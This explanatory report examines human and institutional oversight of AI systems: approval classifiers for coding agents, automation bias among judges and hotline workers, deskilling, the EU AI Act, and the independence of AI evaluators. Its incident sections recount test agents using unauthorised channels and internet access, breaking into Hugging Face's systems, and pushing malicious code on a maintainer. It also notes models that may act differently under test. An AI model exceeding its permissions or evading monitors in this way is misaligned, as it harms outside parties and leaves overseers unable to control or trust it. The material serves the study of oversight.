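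The August post gives no false veto rate for the testers or the classifier, so it can't show whether the classifier is better than the testers at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or just blocks more of both. The earlier post does give a rate for the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from Anthropic employees' sessions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

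In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, a classifier with these rates would catch about 8 harmful actions and make about 4 false vetoes. The careful overseer also caught 8 but made about 50 false vetoes. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, about one in six of the classifier's blocks would be correct. These false vetoes do little damage because Claude usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

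In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over any classifier here because they know what they meant, but they lose it if they don't read the approval prompt.

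Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The difference is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged classifier sessions three times as often as manual ones, perhaps because they run longer, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be slightly higher with the classifier.

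The company published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and in October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It also advertises that teams using the classifier ship about 25% more code changes. It concedes that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence favours the classifier over approving actions out of habit, but there is little evidence on how it compares with careful review.

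### Plans, tests and quick looks

Permission prompts are only part of how developers oversee agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, and reviewed what it produced. They rarely watched it work, and when they noticed trouble midway, they often did so from a crude sign such as an unusually long run. Similar signs may have prompted some of the interruptions that Anthropic interprets as active monitoring.

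They gave planning much more attention. Several broke tasks into small pieces or wrote part of the solution themselves, so there would be less to review and repair later. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code. It's also sensible, since a developer can correct a misunderstanding in a plan before it spreads through dozens of files.

Developers relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the work afterwards. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another had more confidence in a report when two agents agreed, which is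 reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can read. Skimming is probably good enough for a prototype that nobody will rely on, and some developers distinguished such work from code that others would build on. Tests can be a strong check, but if the agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding may cause errors in both. For that reason, one developer in the study wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests.

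The interviews record what developers say they do, and such accounts can be wrong. Pilots in earlier research "remembered" checks they had never made. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and agents that work for hours leave far more to review.

### People who overrule a score

Some overseers do correct the AI system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records. If the predicted risk was above a certain level, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

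The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the scores, often by replacing information with zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens. Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

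A worker who ignored the scores would also seem to correct them, so De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether the tool had changed decisions at all. Workers investigated 58% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, so they evidently weren't ignoring it. But with the tool in place, they investigated such cases about equally often whether the displayed score was right or far too low. If the displayed scores had caused the increase, workers should have investigated the understated cases less often. Perhaps the tool led workers to consult the records more closely in general, or perhaps there were too few badly understated cases to reveal a difference.

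Workers could agree with the recalculated score and still be wrong about a child. The best evidence that they were right is that, within the same band of scores, the county went on to provide services in more than half of the understated cases they sent for investigation, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases they closed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons the workers succeeded. The workers could still hear the call and look up the original records, which contained the correct information, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. New workers who have always had a score might do worse.

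Judges who overrule bail algorithms have a much poorer record. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from its recommendation, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The data came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have offended if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with this, so their finding depends on the assumptions behind those methods.

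A call worker could discover that a score rested on missing records by looking at the records, but a judge can improve on a properly calculated score only by knowing something about the defendant's future behaviour that the score doesn't reflect. People can therefore be useful for catching malfunctions even if they seldom improve on a predictor that is working properly.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used more relevant private information and reacted less to highly salient events. A court could in principle let only such judges override the algorithm, but it would need a long record of outcomes to identify them.

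Judges may also follow an algorithm because it protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this is because a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks, since a judge who releases someone against advice is more exposed if that person commits a crime.

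Holding overseers publicly accountable can also make them follow an algorithm's recommendations more often without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

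### Loss of skill

The Allegheny workers could check the score because they knew how to work without it. The best-known evidence that such skills fade comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before their centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

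A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the software caused the drop. The patients, season or workload may have differed between the two periods. Once doctors had the software, the cases they handled without it may also have been different. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such factors, but they could adjust only for factors they had measured.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and in 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that increase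 disappeared once the analysis allowed for which doctor had performed each examination. The three who had found the fewest growths at the start did few examinations in the last phase.

The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the software is gone. Even if it does, that would be of little help in oversight, where the overseer normally keeps working with the system.

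Neither study measured how well doctors notice the software's mistakes. Finding a growth unaided and noticing that the software has missed one are related skills, but a doctor could plausibly lose one without losing the other.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a broader claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents think less critically, practise less and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they approve more. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training may favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review even shallower. They present this loop as a possibility and offer no new data. They draw partly on the interview study with developers, which Passi also co-wrote, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

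Their argument involves both a loss of attention and a loss of skill, which probably need different remedies. Attention can decline within a session, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's testers, and a break may restore it. Skill presumably fades more slowly, and a break won't restore it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation for fatigue, and regular work without AI to preserve expertise.

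Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would let an organisation measure the reviewer's catch rate, which ordinary approval records don't show, but a precise estimate takes many planted errors. With only 20, a reviewer who catches 80% on average could easily score from 65% to 95%. They acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

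They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This is a good reason to think that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Many Claude Code users have already adapted by turning off the authorisation prompts.

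### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Ordinary coding agents would usually fall outside these categories.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or in some cases August 2, 2028. There is no record of enforcement yet, so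 the debate about Article 14 concerns its wording.

Under Article 14, providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act mentions no other psychological bias, and they found almost nothing in its legislative history to explain the choice. A provider that took the wording literally might encourage overseers to distrust the system, for example by displaying doubts about every output. Overseers who wrongly veto outputs as a result can also violate people's rights.

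The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews, how long they have and what happens to reviewers who disagree with the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 together oblige deployers to act as well. They call this reading plausible, but a court might not accept it.

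They also argue that a simple notice about automation bias would not be enough for a provider to comply, because Article 14 demands effective oversight and the measures therefore have to work. The evidence on whether awareness of the bias helps is mixed. Explaining the bias to Skitka's students helped only when they were given a wrong instruction. One developer in the interviews was aware of trusting the agent, but had never used the code library in question and saw no alternative.

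Proving a violation would be difficult. A single wrong decision can't show that an overseer was biased, because a careful person may make the same mistake. Investigators would need many decisions, or an expert's assessment of the working conditions, perhaps with timestamps showing how quickly overseers approved decisions. They would also need to know which decisions were wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring system to illustrate the problem. Its provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Out of ten women and ten men, the system invites three women and four men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold either.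 Whether the overseer was right to accept the list depends on a standard that the parties may dispute.

The Act also exempts some systems with a listed purpose from the high-risk category. One ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider itself decides whether the system qualifies, before putting it on the market. But automation bias may cause people to follow a system that was only meant to support them. The exemption therefore relies on human review that may be flawed, and it removes the duty to make overseers aware of the bias.

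EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, may be stricter than the AI Act. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether an automated score had been decisive for a later loan decision, even if a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making an automated decision under data protection law.

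They propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and should cover other biases. This would let the requirements change as evidence accumulates. It would also give much discretion to whoever decides what the research shows, and industry may have a strong influence on the bodies that write such standards.

### Whether the law should require a human check

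Ben Green, who conducted the bail experiments with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules of this kind can do harm. He writes that most research shows that people cannot provide the oversight policymakers expect. In his view, the rules then create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. They also make the vendors and officials responsible for the algorithms less accountable, because a human overseer was supposed to catch the errors.

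Green's empirical claim fits the testers and the judges much better than the call workers. His argument about accountability is harder to answer because it applies even to an overseer who catches some errors. If an overseer catches 14% of the dangerous commands, a company that treats this person as its safeguard has an excuse for the other 86%, and the person gets the blame for them.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) sets out the case for keeping people involved. People may correct errors and biases, they can be held responsible when an AI system can't, and they can respond to individual circumstances. For example, a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings can extend a deadline, where a fixed standard would fail the student. The teacher is making an exception to the standard, even though the algorithm applied it correctly.

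Studies of overrides can easily miss this benefit. If researchers judge bail decisions by whether defendants later commit offences or miss court, they will count it as an error when a judge releases a parent for the sake of the children and the parent fails to appear. The judge may have known the risk and thought it worth taking. Many overrides will be careless or prejudiced, but a low accuracy score alone doesn't show that a decision was bad.

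The best argument for having people check a system for errors comes from Allegheny County, where call workers limited the damage from a fault that the county hadn't yet noticed. They could do this because they had information that didn't pass through the faulty calculation. A person who sees only the system's output, or has no time to look at anything else, offers much less protection. The law would do more for safety by requiring that reviewers have independent information and time to use it than by requiring a person's approval.

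The argument from responsibility also has conditions, because it's unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had neither the time nor the authority to change. Article 26 covers competence, training, authority and support, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act has no provisions on the duration of oversight. Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often as their sessions went on, so limiting how long one person spends approving commands may matter as much as that person's qualifications.

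## Auditors, evaluators and agencies as overseers: case reports and a field experiment

An auditing firm or a government agency can fail as an overseer even if everyone who works there is alert and competent. The companies it inspects may pay it and decide what it sees. It may also have too few people and too little time, a minister to please, or other business with the company it is judging. An individual reviewer can face some of these pressures, but not always. For example, a coding agent doesn't pay the programmer who checks its commands.

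Most of these pressures push towards approval, so hiring three auditors instead of one won't help much if the inspected company chose and paid all three.

### Money, access, time and interests

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use a standard example to warn that money can bias auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. AI evaluators can have subtler ties. Some may come from AI companies and still hold shares that they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work for a company they are assessing.

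Refusing payment from AI companies removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, doesn't charge the companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that it works with unreleased models and uses companies' products for free, which "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". A company could seriously harm METR by not inviting it back.

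Companies also control what evaluators can learn and publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR stated this condition at the top of the report, so readers can allow for it, but they can't tell what difference it made.

Government evaluators run into similar limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI claimed to have fixed a weakness in those safeguards and said that its own external testing had confirmed the fix. The public therefore had to rely on the company to know whether the fix worked, which was the point that most needed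 an independent check.

Evaluators are often short of time as well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate the model Astra before its release. It got four, and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If an evaluator had a 10% chance each day of finding a particular flaw, for example, its chance of finding it would be about 34% in four days and 88% in 20. A clean result after four days is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a reader who sees only "external testers found no problem" could not know that.

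Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". Political pressure on agencies is harder to document. Just before a vote, elected judges were more likely to follow advice to detain someone, which shows that political pressure can change decisions. An agency might feel similar pressure if its government is keen to attract AI investment.

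### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that auditors' conflicts of interest cause false reports, and that changing auditors' terms of work can reduce them, comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the trial with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from an outside firm, which was supposed to measure their emissions on three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

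The system's formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors whose reports were inaccurate. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements alone would have cost, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

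All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. For a random half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
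- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these repeat readings showed them to be.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a sample of them, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with the true values there too.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file such a false report, a fall of 80%, which leaves about 6%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

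The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest audit, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Even though the agency rechecks only one reading in five, a dishonest auditor's risk grows with each reading they invent. If the agency picks readings independently, it has about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of ten invented readings.

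Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each contributed, or whether the central pool would have worked without the repeat visits. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

The result supports the general lesson for AI that competent auditors may file false reports under one set of terms and much more honest ones under another. It also suggests that rotating auditors isn't enough, since Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant.

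Other features of the trial will be hard to reproduce. A technical agency can go back to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests on the same model, which would expose invented or careless results but not a badly designed test.

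The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant, whereas NPR found in September 2026 that no law required AI companies to undergo third-party evaluation. Random assignment would probably also achieve less in AI, because there are only a few leading companies and qualified evaluators, and each evaluator will want to stay on good terms with all the companies. Finally, an auditor in Gujarat who wanted the truth could take a reading on the next visit, but an AI evaluator who wants it may have no access to the model.

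### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had already noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an unauthorised channel and that agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced the alert to agents and decided that the evaluation could continue.

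After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, repaired the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The people leading the response did not know about the agents' channel or understand the significance of the agents' messages. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on July 11.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents in its own systems.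 The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them. OpenAI thus discovered that the intruders were its own agents, and made this public on July 21.

The decision on June 27 was a false approval, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The decision may have seemed more reasonable to the person on call than it does in hindsight. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The failure to pass on what the internal team saw in May is harder to excuse. A single overseer can't make that kind of error, because the error is one part of an organisation not knowing what another part knows.

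Hugging Face met a false veto during its own investigation, when it tried to use leading AI models through commercial services to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines. The filters hindered the victim of the attack, while OpenAI had been running its agents with reduced safeguards.

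### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI then allowed an outside investigation, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of people losing control of AI. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which had failed to stop the agents, as well as the quality of the company's own investigation and the adequacy of its planned remedies.

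The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' work. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the model mainly responsible. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They say that, apart from omissions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

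They also tested whether the records were complete. OpenAI had given them a large collection of the agents' messages, so they picked 100 at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The test isn't foolproof, since OpenAI supplied both sets of records, but a company that wanted to hide something would have had to alter both consistently.

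The investigators originally planned to take two days, which would have left them with less complete records. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators received a broader set of nearly 1,200 only on their third visit. They revised their report significantly after each return, so stopping on schedule would have given the public a less reliable account. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. It would also involve looking for the training that had encouraged the behaviour and judging whether the developer's remedies were likely to work.

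No small team could have read all the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if the average had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages by hand. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of the model, which OpenAI provided free.

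GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, as about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they expect that others remain. They also say that they might not have detected deliberate deception. In a later post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

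The investigators relied on the summaries because they had no practical alternative, and they knew the summaries were unreliable, so "automation bias" is a poor description of what happened. They could have reduced the risk by having another company's model read a sample of the same transcripts, because it would have been less likely to share every blind spot. Their main findings about who communicated with whom are better supported than their descriptions of what the agents intended, because they could trace messages between two sets of records.

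### The maintainer who refused the code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused it despite the agent's efforts to win approval.

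The maintainer's refusal is a clear success for a human overseer. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but their task was quite different, since they were approving requests from a tool they had put to work themselves, while the maintainer was judging a stranger's contribution to an established project. We also can't infer from one refusal how often maintainers catch such code. AISI concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

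AISI's performance as an overseer was mixed. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and within an hour had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines, but the unauthorised behaviour had started on July 25. The agency had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran and relied on general security monitoring, which detected the traffic after the fact. It had allowed internet access and had the developers' filters switched off to measure the models' full abilities. AISI writes that it didn't reconsider this risk quickly enough as models improved. It has found no evidence of resulting harm and plans an independent review with METR.

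AISI's experience shows that outside evaluators, usually proposed as a source of safety, can also create risks for people who have never heard of them, because they run capable models under unusually permissive conditions. Each additional organisation with this kind of access needs its own security and someone to check it.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

After these incidents, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company on September 12. An evaluator inside the company might see a problem develop during training, rather than only its result in the finished model. On September 29, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

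Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that in December 2025 they had announced a partnership, which includes a business group they run together. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address it.

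None of this shows that Accenture will be lenient with Anthropic. A large firm may survive the loss of a client more easily than a small nonprofit would, and it has a reputation to protect, but the same was true of Arthur Andersen. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits in which the nonprofits would use their own money.

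OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms for each:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
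| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; both intend a longer follow-up in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

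Critics replied that this fell far short of an employee's access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

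OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI to formally confirm what they have learned in conversation.

Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers can learn that something is missing, but they do little for an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

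None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, as thezvi points out. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident left out much the same thing. OpenAI notes that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Both thezvi and Mother Jones conclude that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, although thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the work is worth doing. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

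The dispute sharpened because OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. The three say they fear that OpenAI is retreating from its promise of employee-like access. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalls that he saw auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

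These accounts could both be true. The employees may have broken a confidentiality rule, and the company may also be retreating from its pledge. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared and what they had permission to share. Either way, other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over contacts of this kind. Some will probably withhold information from assessors as a result, even when they are allowed to share it.

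### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that leading AI companies should pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and an assessor could work with one company only for a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

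The proposal resembles the first two changes in Gujarat, where the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. It doesn't clearly include anything like the unannounced repeat visits or pay for accuracy. Such a fund could add them by paying a second team to rerun a random sample of tests and publishing the differences. The fund would also not be fully independent of the companies, since Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial money.

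Funding alone wouldn't give assessors access. METR takes no fee, but OpenAI still decided what METR could examine. Kokotajlo argues that the law should require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. An evaluator with a legal right to see the records would have less to lose by publishing an unwelcome report.

Some public authorities already have powers that evaluators lack. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. Such legal action can force a company to hand over documents it would not volunteer, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong. It may also make companies more cautious about what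 their staff write down.

### When the overseer is the danger

Better access and funding would help an overseer who wants to prevent harm. But some overseers may have other aims, and an obedient AI system carries out its controller's aims whatever they are. Today, a leader who wants to rig an election or spy on political opponents needs help from many people, such as officials, engineers and police officers. Some of them may refuse or talk to the press, and that risk probably deters many such plans. If obedient AI systems could do their work, the leader would need far fewer people to agree, and making the systems more reliably obedient would increase the danger.

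The controller might be a government, the head of a company or a few employees with access to its most capable models. The restrictions on public users may not apply to them. OpenAI and AISI both ran models with safeguards reduced or switched off for legitimate testing, and someone with the same access could do so for other purposes.

The assessments that OpenAI announced in November aren't designed to detect whether a model would help its developer do something terrible. Apollo is examining whether models could work against their developers' intentions, and a model that would give such help could still pass every test of that kind.

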